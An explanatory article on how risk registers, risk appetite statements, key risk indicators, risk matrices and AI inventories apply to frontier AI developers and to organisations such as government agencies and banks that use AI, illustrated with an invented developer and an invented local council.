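# Risk registers, risk appetite statements and key risk indicators in AI companies

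## What are risk registers, risk appetite statements and key risk indicators?

Risk registers, risk appetite statements and key risk indicators are tools that organisations use to manage risk. A risk register is an up-to-date list of an organisation's risks that records each one's cause, rating, controls, owner and planned action. A risk appetite statement sets out in writing the kinds and amount of risk the organisation will accept. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurement, such as the share of a bank's borrowers who are behind on their payments, that is used as a proxy for the level of a risk and has a threshold attached. Banks, insurers and industrial firms used all three before anyone adapted them to artificial intelligence.

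The tools are part of enterprise risk management (ERM), in which an organisation's leaders look at all its significant risks together instead of leaving each department to deal with its own. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists financial, legal, operational, safety, reputational and supply-chain risks among those senior leaders must weigh alongside cybersecurity.

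Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO and COSO. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Its general guidelines on risk management, ISO 31000, are in their second edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint venture of five American accounting and auditing associations. It issued an enterprise risk management (ERM) framework in 2004, and the current version is COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017).

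### The risk management cycle

Quinn and colleagues note that ISO, COSO and the US government's budget office all describe roughly the same steps. At a lender, for example, staff list what could go wrong, such as borrowers defaulting, a fraudster opening accounts or a computer system failing. They rate each risk, usually by how likely it is and how much damage it would do, and compare the rating with what the lender has said it will accept. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a paper for COSO, describes a financial company that wanted to keep its losses on bad loans at or below 0.25% of its loan portfolio.

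If expected losses are higher than that, the lender has to act. It can stop making the loans, check applicants more strictly so that fewer of them default, take collateral so that each default costs less, pass part of the loss to an insurer, or knowingly keep the risk as it is. ISO calls this step risk treatment, and its definition covers all of these options. The definition is in ISO's vocabulary standard, ISO 31073, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). This list may be too broad for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves out transferring a risk and accepting it, because neither reduces the harm.

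The lender then tracks its actual losses and earlier signs of trouble, such as late payments. The company in Rittenberg and Martens's example expected significant remediation once loan losses passed 0.28%. Staff report the results to senior managers and the board, who may change the controls, the lending strategy or the appetite, and the cycle starts again. The company in the example reviewed its appetite every year, and its board reviewed it again whenever the economic outlook changed significantly.

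### How the three tools depend on one another

The register holds the information people need at each step. In a large organisation, several registers feed into a shorter risk profile, which ranks only the most significant risks for senior leaders. But a register alone is not enough to decide which risks to treat. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes an illustrative register for an AI company with two risks: outsiders misusing a model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, and a state stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Both are rated 15. The register shows that the two risks rank equally and that the cyberattack risk is rising, but not whether a rating of 15 is acceptable. The company needs a stated risk appetite to judge that, so COSO has organisations rank risks by severity "in the context of risk appetite"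 before they choose a response.

A risk appetite statement has a similar weakness without indicators, because nobody can tell when the organisation has breached it. If a hospital declares a low appetite for risks to patient safety, almost any year's record could be made to fit. Rittenberg and Martens accept that a word like "low" is clear enough for some organisations, but they also call such statements vague and difficult to put into practice. They describe a health services organisation that attached figures to its statement. It aimed to treat critically ill patients within 15 minutes and all emergency patients within two hours, and it accepted that 5% of the time a patient whose life was not in danger might wait up to four hours. Staff can time these waits, so they can tell when the organisation has exceeded its stated limits.

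Indicators in turn depend on the other two tools. The register shows which risks are worth measuring, and the appetite statement gives a basis for setting the thresholds. The company then uses the readings to revise the ratings in the register.

### Basic terms

The table gives the meanings that apply from here on, with a lender again as the illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Example: a lender |
|---|---|---|
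| Control | Anything that lowers the likelihood or the harm of a risk; for AI models, also a safeguard | Credit checks on applicants |
| Inherent risk | The level of a risk before counting controls | Losses to expect if the bank lent to every applicant |
| Residual risk | The level of a risk that remains after counting controls | Losses to expect with the credit checks working as they do |
| Risk capacity | The most risk an organisation could bear before it fails or breaks a binding constraint | Losses that would push capital below the legal minimum |
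| Risk appetite | The total amount and the types of risk an organisation chooses to take in pursuit of its aims | Willingness to lend to small firms but not to speculate in currencies, with a cap on total losses |
| Risk tolerance | The maximum level of one specified harm that the organisation will accept, ideally a probability and a severity | At most a 1% chance a year of losing more than $50 million to fraud |
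| Risk limit | A measurable ceiling for a team, product or activity, which keeps the whole within appetite | A maximum sum that one branch may lend |
| Key risk indicator | A measured signal that stands in for the level of a risk, with a threshold attached | Share of borrowers more than 30 days late |
| Risk owner | The person answerable for keeping a risk within its limit, as distinct from those who run the controls | The head of consumer lending |

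Residual risk is the least certain of these quantities. ISO warns that controls may not have the effect their designers assume, and the vocabulary standard adds that residual risk can include unidentified risks. A low residual rating therefore depends partly on a judgment about how well the controls work.

"Appetite" and "tolerance" cause the most confusion, because different traditions use them differently. ISO 31000 defines eight terms but neither of these, and organisations that follow it judge risks against "risk criteria" instead. The ISO vocabulary standard defines appetite as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. It defines tolerance as the organisation's *readiness* to bear residual risk to achieve its objectives, which is closer to an attitude than to a number. That standard does not define risk register, inherent risk, risk capacity or key risk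 indicator.

The COSO tradition defines tolerance more narrowly and practically. Rittenberg and Martens, quoting the 2004 framework, define it as the acceptable variation around a specific objective. In one of their examples, a maker of wood products aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet but lets production staff go up to 1.5 if cheaper materials save at least 10% of the cost. In bank supervision, the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) dropped the word "tolerance" and kept only "appetite" and "limits".

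Writers on AI have revived the term "tolerance" and made it central. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, preferably stated as a probability and a severity. One of its examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the term in the same way.

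So a company that announces a "low tolerance for misuse" could be describing its attitude to misuse, the variation it accepts around a target, or a hard ceiling on harm. In the table, a tolerance is a hard ceiling on one specified harm. Boultwood (2025), writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, defines the word in nearly the same way. Under this definition, the 0.25% ceiling on loan losses that Rittenberg and Martens present as an appetite is a tolerance, because it concerns a single kind of loss.

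### The same tools at AI companies

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train some of today's most capable general-purpose models. The closest thing they publish to a risk appetite statement is a safety framework, a policy on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Companies use at least seven names for these documents, including "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers agreed to publish frameworks.

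Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Such a threshold doesn't specify how likely an attack is or how many people would die. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards and found that the thresholds were only implicitly connected to likelihood and severity. Campos and colleagues treat a capability threshold as the threshold on a key risk indicator, and distinguish it from the risk tolerance it is supposed to enforce.

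Some frameworks also cover misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Unlike misuse, misalignment does not require a malicious person.

When companies divide up risk management work, they often start from the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. Managers who run an activity own its risks, risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors independently check that the arrangement works. Campos and colleagues propose much the same split for AI developers, with a chief risk officer who runs the process but owns none of the risks.

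Public rules are now relevant to these tools too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One chapter covers the most serious risks from the most capable models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state.

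### What makes AI hard for these tools

The lender has decades of data on defaults, and according to Boultwood, organisations often base their first key risk indicators on historical data of that sort. A developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon has almost no such data. It also can't wait for the data to build up, because the first few events might be irreversible or kill a great many people. The usual substitute is a step-by-step model of how the harm would unfold, with an estimate for each step. Campos and colleagues favour this approach, but they concede that the field still lacked a detailed understanding of how AI harms would come about, and that existing methods could not rigorously show that a given set of controls keeps risk below a stated tolerance.

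A second difficulty is that AI models change faster than standards and risk ratings do. ISO reviews its standards every five years. ISO 31000 dates from 2018, and ISO now lists it for revision. Frontier developers release more capable models within months, and an existing model can gain abilities after training when someone connects it to new tools or finds a better way to prompt it. A rating that a risk committee agreed last quarter may therefore describe a model that the company has since improved or replaced. For this reason, Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their capability tests throughout training and after release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and their co-authors add that the pace also keeps scientific consensus from settling long enough for a standard to record it.

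The third difficulty is that most of the harm could fall on people outside the company. A lender's risk appetite is a judgement about its own losses, because it loses its own money when a loan goes bad, but nearly all the victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the developer. ERM's standard definitions don't require companies to distinguish harm to themselves from harm to others. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and on a narrow reading a developer could rate the attack by the resulting lawsuits and lost customers. Rittenberg and Martens mention companies that embraced a high appetite for regulatory risk because fines cost less than compliance. They criticise one that ignored many health and safety rules for failing to grasp the danger of being shut down by the government, but their argument doesn't consider injuries to workers.

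The definition can cover public safety, because ISO notes that objectives may concern health and safety. A developer could therefore make public safety one of its objectives and rate risks against it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues prefer to start from a different standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

Even with that definition, someone has to decide how much harm to outsiders is acceptable. Campos and colleagues argue that, in principle, regulators should decide this through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in aviation. Until regulators do so, the researchers say developers should set a tolerance themselves, in consultation with the public, and justify and document any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

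## How is a risk register built and scored?

Organisations lay out register entries differently. Quinn and colleagues offer a template with twelve fields, including a description, a likelihood, an impact, the cost of the response, an owner and a status. They suggest keeping the longer history of each risk in a separate, linked record so that the register stays short. Ziosi and colleagues add that a register should document how staff identified the risks, what they assumed, and what has changed since the last version.

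Larkfield AI, an invented frontier developer, wants to register the risk of someone misusing its model to make a biological weapon. It scores likelihood and impact on five-point scales, and counts harm to the public as well as its own losses. Its likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Larkfield takes these from the UK's National Risk Register, as listed in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), and applies them to a single year. Its impact bands start at under $1 million, rise tenfold at each step and end at over $1 billion, with deaths converted into money. The table compares a vague entry with one that staff could act on.

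| Field | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Powerful AI | The model can troubleshoot laboratory work that would otherwise need an expert, and anyone can open an account |
| Event | AI safety risk | A person with little laboratory experience gets past the safeguards and uses the model's help to make and release a pathogen |
| Consequence | Serious harm | Mass illness and death among the public |
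| Inherent rating | High | Likelihood 2 (0.2–1% a year), impact 5 (over $1 billion), score 10 |
| Controls | Safety policies | Training the model to refuse; automatic screening of biology requests; identity checks on researchers who want fuller access; suspension of suspicious accounts |
| Residual rating | Medium | Likelihood 1 (under 0.2% a year), impact 5, score 5; provisional until outside testing ends |
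| Owner | Research team | The head of biological safety, by name |
| Action | Continue to monitor | Pay outside specialists to attack the screening for six weeks, and fix what they find by 26 February 2027 |
| Review date | Annual | 15 March 2027, or sooner if Larkfield releases a new model, connects this one to new tools or confirms a bypass |

### What each field is for

The cause is an existing fact, and the event is what might happen because of it. UK government project guidance also separates the two, describing causes as things that "are not risks in themselves". Larkfield's model already has its laboratory skills, but it is uncertain whether somebody will use them to make a weapon. Separating the cause from the event shows staff that they could either make the model less skilled at this work or make it harder for the wrong person to get its help.

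The inherent rating is partly a guess, because Larkfield has never released the model without safeguards. Quinn and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by rating "current risk", reasoning that nearly every organisation has already done something about its risks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database lists 2,206 proposed measures that can inform the controls field. Researchers extracted them from 47 documents and warn that the database does not show which measures organisations use or how well they work. Ziosi and colleagues also find little evidence of effectiveness, because many AI controls are new and some have no sustained record in real use. Larkfield's residual rating is provisional because the drop from likelihood 2 to likelihood 1 relies on safeguards that nobody has fully tested.

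The owner is one named person, who is harder to choose when several teams each control part of the risk. The action has a deadline. The review is due in March, but certain events trigger an earlier one because the model may change before then.

The vague entry "AI safety risk" would be of little use to staff, who could not tell whether the risk had already happened, which policy to improve, or what would justify moving it from medium to low. Quinn and colleagues give a good example of a precise description from outside AI, in which construction work severs an important fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the organisation loses access to its financial systems. Staff who read that description would know to inspect the cable.

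Register entries can also be too specific. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for defence projects, warns about "accident splitting", in which analysts divide one safety issue into several accidents that each appear less risky. If Larkfield wrote a separate entry for every pathogen, each might fall in the lowest likelihood band even if their combined likelihood did not.

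### Where AI entries come from

Many developers could start from a published taxonomy. The best known is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature. Campos and colleagues want developers to work through such lists, leaving out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and recording their reasons. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the MIT repository has many overlapping entries, so a company that copied it directly would count some risks several times. Ziosi and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness.

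A taxonomy supplies a heading such as "biological weapons". Turning that heading into a register entry requires threat modelling, which in AI usually means working out the steps by which someone could use a system to cause harm. (In cybersecurity, the term means working out how someone could attack the system itself.) Analysts can work forwards from what the model can do or backwards from the harm. One way to work backwards is to draw a fishbone diagram, with the harm as the fish's head and the possible causes as its bones. This works less well when causes reinforce each other, as when competing companies push each other to release models sooner.

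In open-ended red-teaming, testers look for risks that the threat modelling missed by trying to get harmful behaviour out of the model without keeping to a list of categories. Campos and colleagues give an example relevant to Larkfield's entry. Developers had tended to attribute biological risk to what a model learned in training, but once models could read very long inputs, they could also draw on material that the user supplied during the conversation. A developer that had relied on removing dangerous biology from the training data would need to rethink its controls.

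Incident data are useful mainly for harms that happen often, and offer little help with rare ones such as a biological attack. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that the reported events may be those that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe.

### Why unknown risks rarely reach the list

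Most of these methods start from risks that somebody has already seen or imagined. Red-teaming is the main exception, but it finds only what testers can provoke in the time they have, and many harms appear only after other companies build a model into their products. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and cover less systematically how people access models and what they connect them to.

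The form probably makes this worse, because an entry needs a cause, a likelihood and an owner, and an engineer with a half-formed worry can't supply any of them. Campos and colleagues suggest a triage process in which odd findings from red-teaming get a quick review first, and a full risk model only if they hold up. This at least gives engineers a way to raise a worry before anyone can score it.

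Older industries have not solved the problem either. *Reducing unknown risk*, a study of industrial safety, reports that major accidents in the Netherlands and Belgium stopped declining after years of improvement. It suggests that accident scenarios missing from companies' risk inventories may largely explain this.

### The risk matrix and its faults

Larkfield's scores come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Staff choose a band on each axis, and the cell where the bands meet gives the rating, usually with a colour from green to red. Larkfield also multiplies the two band numbers, so a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5 give a score of 10. The EU's Code of Practice lists risk scores and matrices among the formats a developer may use for its estimates.

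Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared matrix ratings with the quantity they are supposed to represent, which for most purposes is expected loss (probability times impact). Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

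A risk grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and each is split into a low and a high band at 0.5. A billing error with a probability of 0.51 and an impact of 0.05 is in the high band for probability and the low band for impact, so it rates "medium". A data leak with a probability of 0.49 and an impact of 0.49 is just inside the low band for both, so it rates "low". But the expected loss from the leak is 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.2401, about nine times the 0.51 × 0.05 = 0.0255 expected from the billing error.

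Cox showed that this misranking can be systematic, not just bad luck near a boundary, when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose that probability and impact always add up to 0.75 on the same grid. Every risk rated "medium" then has an expected loss below 0.125, and every risk rated "low" has one of 0.125 or more. The matrix gets every comparison between the two groups backwards, so a manager would do better choosing at random. An AI company's register may well have this pattern, with mild weekly events such as offensive answers and short outages at one end and a rare, severe event such as a biological attack at the other.

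*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both fall in the top frequency band, so the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating because each spill is worse, even though the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds over a week.

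Cox also proved which colour schemes avoid the worst errors, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out the proof step by step. Every red risk should have a higher expected loss than every green one, a small increase in risk should not turn green straight into red, and risks of equal size should share a colour as far as the grid allows, at least at the extremes. Under these conditions, the whole of the lowest likelihood band has to be green, whatever the impact. That band runs down to zero, so it includes catastrophes so improbable that their expected loss is almost nothing, and the grid can't separate them from more likely ones in the same band.

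Larkfield's residual biological risk would therefore be green. Many designers would reject that rating. In one of the matrices that the Ministry of Defence reproduces, a catastrophe of "incredible" improbability is in class C, one step above the lowest class. This keeps catastrophes out of the lowest class, but it means the matrix cannot meet all of Cox's conditions.

### What goes wrong when companies multiply the bands

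The numbers 1 to 5 rank the bands but don't measure the distance between them, so multiplying them has no defined meaning, as Krisper argues. For example, the residual biological risk in Larkfield's register scores 1 × 5 = 5. Short service outages, which are nearly certain every year and cost about $200,000 in total, also score 5 × 1 = 5. If the biological attack has a 0.1% chance a year and would do $2 billion of damage, its expected loss is $2 million a year, ten times that of the outages.

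The top impact band has no upper limit, which makes the comparison much worse. An engineered pandemic that did $2 trillion of damage would fall in the same band as the $2 billion attack. At the same 0.1% chance, it would still score 5, even though its expected loss would be $2 billion a year, ten thousand times that of the outages.

Adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them partly fixes this. If each band on both axes is ten times the one below, the sum follows expected loss fairly well, and a shipping matrix in the Ministry of Defence guidance uses this method. A risk at likelihood 3 and impact 3 is then about as large as one at likelihood 1 and impact 5, and both score 6. Multiplying gives 9 for the middling risk and 5 for the rare catastrophe, and underrating rare catastrophes is a bad error for a frontier developer. Addition is still coarse, since the risk within a single cell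 can vary by a factor of 100.

### The case for keeping matrices

Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution, and defenders point out that this is not a call to abolish them. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values them for keeping a workshop on track and getting people to argue about the risks, which Talbot thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also objects that the impact categories in Cox's paper are a poor example of how to define them. That objection is fair, but clearer definitions would not fix the billing-error example, where every number is exact.

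It is less clear how often the errors matter in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. The "low" category held risks that differed a thousandfold. Yet the matrix put the real infections in the low and medium categories in the right order, and the researchers found a reversal only after adding artificial data points generated from the pattern in the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Their data contained no high or very high risks, so the test provides little evidence about the part of the grid that matters most to an AI developer.

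Sutherland and colleagues tested whether risk matrices communicate well in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix did not always help readers more than a short paragraph of text. Labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 improved understanding, presumably because readers could see how quickly the scale rises. The participants were members of the public, and professional risk managers may do better.

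The Ministry of Defence's position on risk matrices seems about right for Larkfield. The ministry recommends them for initial sorting and for deciding which level of management should look at a risk. It advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, and notes that experts who know the matrix may lower their estimates to attract less scrutiny. Larkfield could reasonably sort its whole register with a matrix, then analyse every risk in the top impact band with another method.

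### Alternatives to a single score

A bow-tie diagram is the simplest alternative, though it doesn't produce a probability. The event goes in the middle, with its causes fanning out on the left and its consequences on the right. Staff mark each control on the path it is supposed to block. Larkfield's diagram would show that all four of its controls are on the left, and that nothing on the right would limit the harm once somebody had released a pathogen.

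A scenario model estimates the likelihood of an event by dividing it into steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year try to use the model to make a weapon, that one in five gets past the safeguards, that one in 200 of those makes a working weapon, and that one in ten of those weapons causes mass deaths. Multiplying gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.001, or about 0.1% a year. If each of the three probabilities could be three times too high or too low, the result could range from about 0.004% to 2.7%. That range covers three of Larkfield's likelihood bands and scores from 5 to 15, but the register showed only a single score of 5.

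*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a structured survey for estimating these figures, in which experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each step, using a procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. Krisper would then have a computer draw values from the ranges many times. The results form a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount, which managers can compare directly with the company's risk appetite. The estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low, so the simulation would show that the ends of Larkfield's range are less probable than the middle.

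Real steps also depend on one another. Someone skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also be better than average in the laboratory, so an average success rate may be too low for the laboratory step. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each affects the next, can represent that dependence, and analysts can update it as new test results arrive. But it needs many more estimates, and Jackson and colleagues report that well-calibrated ones are hard to get from experts. Their review found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods.

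## Why do organisations that use AI start with an inventory of their systems?

Larkfield knows which model it is rating because it built the model, but an organisation that only uses AI may not know that it has any. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes one such case. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, hired a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me did this partly with AI. Officials who don't know about the AI can't rate the risk that it will wrongly reject a taxpayer, and they can't assign that risk an owner.

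Organisations that use AI often begin with an AI inventory, a record of their AI models, systems and uses. The risk register lists what could go wrong with them. One inventory entry may lead to several register entries, or to none if the use is harmless.

### Models, systems and use cases

An inventory can list models, systems or use cases, and people often confuse the three. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the software people use to reach the model, including its screens and its connections to data. A use case is a job that people do with the system.

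Westmere, an invented local council, buys access to a single language model and uses it for three jobs.

| Use case | System | What a mistake could do | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing adverts for swimming lessons | Chat window open to all staff | An advert gives the wrong price and the council pays refunds | Low |
| Sorting benefit applications by urgency | Benefits case software | A family in urgent need waits weeks longer | Medium |
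| Recommending which benefit applications to refuse | Benefits case software | An eligible family loses income it depends on | High |

Westmere's inventory would have one entry if it listed models, two if it listed systems and three if it listed use cases. Only the list of use cases would separate all three jobs, because staff use the same software to sort applications and to get recommendations to refuse them. If the council gave the model a single rating, it would have to apply the same checks to swimming adverts and benefit decisions, which would be either too strict for the adverts or too weak for the decisions.

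The same model can carry different risks in different jobs, even if it performs equally well in each. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in 2% of its outputs, whatever the task. Staff can correct the ten errors it makes in 500 adverts, but in 10,000 benefit applications it makes 200 bad recommendations, some of which will leave people without money for rent. US bank supervisors say in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it, and they advise banks to consider further analysis before extending a model beyond its original purpose.

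The IRS had extended a model in this way. It developed a tool to help select tax returns to audit for research, and two other business units later used it to choose which taxpayers to audit for non-compliance. A single inventory entry covered all three uses. GAO wanted separate entries, because each use affects different taxpayers and may have its own risks. IRS officials disagreed, saying all three had a similar goal. They also defended an entry that combined a tool for translating computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code. GAO's argument seems stronger for the audit tool, since each new use exposes another group of people to its errors.

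The inventory still needs to record the model. If the supplier releases an update that makes the model worse at arithmetic, all three of Westmere's uses could get worse on the same day. The council could list its AI by use case and link each entry to a system and a model, so that staff can find every use of a faulty model.

### What a useful record contains

Federal agencies must follow a detailed template for their AI inventories. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules for federal AI use in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 and listed the inventory fields in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The table adapts those fields to Westmere's riskiest use of AI and adds a few.

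| Field | Westmere's entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BEN-014, never reused |
| Purpose | Recommend which new housing benefit applications to refuse |
| Permitted use | New applications only, not reviews of existing claims |
| Stage and start date | Pilot, since 1 September 2026 |
| Owner | The head of benefits, by name |
| Supplier, system and model | The name of each, with the model's version |
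| Data | Income, rent and household records, including personal data |
| Output and its role | A recommendation with reasons; a caseworker decides |
| Risk tier and reason | High, because a wrong refusal removes income a household depends on |
| Checks | Test on 2,000 past applications; monthly comparison of refusal rates between groups |
| Fallback and appeal | Caseworkers can process applications by hand; applicants can ask for a second person to decide |
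| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the council extends its use |

The federal template has a field for the supplier's name but none for the name or version of the underlying model. If an agency learned of a fault in a particular model, it might have to ask each team whether it used that model. The template also has a field for an email address rather than a named owner.

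The identifier matters because names and descriptions change. OMB requires agencies to list a retired use for one more year and never to reuse its identifier, so that readers can follow each use from one inventory to the next. The federal technology news outlet FedScoop reports in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that not every agency follows these rules.

A good description of a system's purpose can also save money. The IRS inventory contained at least six tools for extracting data from paper tax forms, bought from different suppliers and spread across five business units. Two other units had separate tools for analysing the same tax form. Staff who worked on one of them told GAO they might not have built it if they had known about the other sooner.

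### Sorting uses into risk tiers

Once an organisation has listed its systems, it sorts them into tiers to decide where to focus. US bank supervisors suggest judging a model's materiality by its exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to know that the model exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. OMB more simply divides uses into "high-impact" and the rest. Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency has to answer nine more questions, including whether it tested the AI beforehand, whether an independent reviewer looked at it and whether people can appeal.

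These extra duties give managers a reason to choose the lower tier. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) criticised the agency over a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. The government's personnel office has also interpreted the category narrowly, advising in an August 2026 memo that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

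Much of the disagreement is about the test of whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In the 2025 inventories, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed to be high-impact under the rules but that the agencies had decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis, and called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

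At Westmere, a caseworker makes the final decision, so the council could argue that the AI's recommendation is not the principal basis for that decision. But if caseworkers accepted 98% of the recommendations without opening the file, the AI would in effect be deciding. Friedler's test would cover this use, but also trivial ones, such as a tool that transcribes an interview with an applicant, so an organisation that adopted the test would probably need a middle tier.

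### From bank models to AI

Banks kept inventories of their models long before they used chatbots. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The regulators were concerned about losses from decisions based on faulty or misused models, such as a formula that underestimates how many borrowers will default. They wanted banks to keep information on every model in use, in development or recently retired, and to put someone in charge of a firm-wide list.

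On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve guidance quoted above. They describe a model inventory as "common industry practice" and let each bank choose the level of detail, provided the inventory has enough information to understand the models' risks, both individually and together. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

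SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and older kinds of AI, but not generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies excluded both as too new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools still fall under the general risk management expectations for banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, objects that bankers must work out the details themselves.

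OCC (2026) partly fills this gap with a framework for bank examiners. It covers generative and agentic AI under the name "Super Intelligence", a term from an October 2026 executive order. Newsroom America reported in early November that the framework is a resource for examiners and does not set new expectations for banks. The OCC suggests classifying a tool by the harm its failure could cause, how much freedom it has to act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

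A bank whose inventory listed only "models" could miss that agent, even though the agent can move customers' money. SR 26-2's definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

Supervisors elsewhere also ask for inventories. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024. Under the first principle, banks should identify their models, keep an inventory and sort the models into tiers. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) went further in October 2026, with guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk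 management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle start a year later. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes an industry handbook that follows the structure of the draft guidelines and explains how to identify AI use, assess its materiality and build an inventory.

Two general frameworks extended the idea beyond finance. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends that organisations have a mechanism to inventory their AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI against which organisations can seek certification. It calls for them to document the data, tools, computing power and people that each AI system depends on.

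### How complete are inventories in practice?

Companies rarely publish their inventories, so the best evidence comes from the US government. A 2020 executive order first required federal agencies to list their AI uses, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* recounts, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12% of them, roughly 430, are high-impact. The total excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

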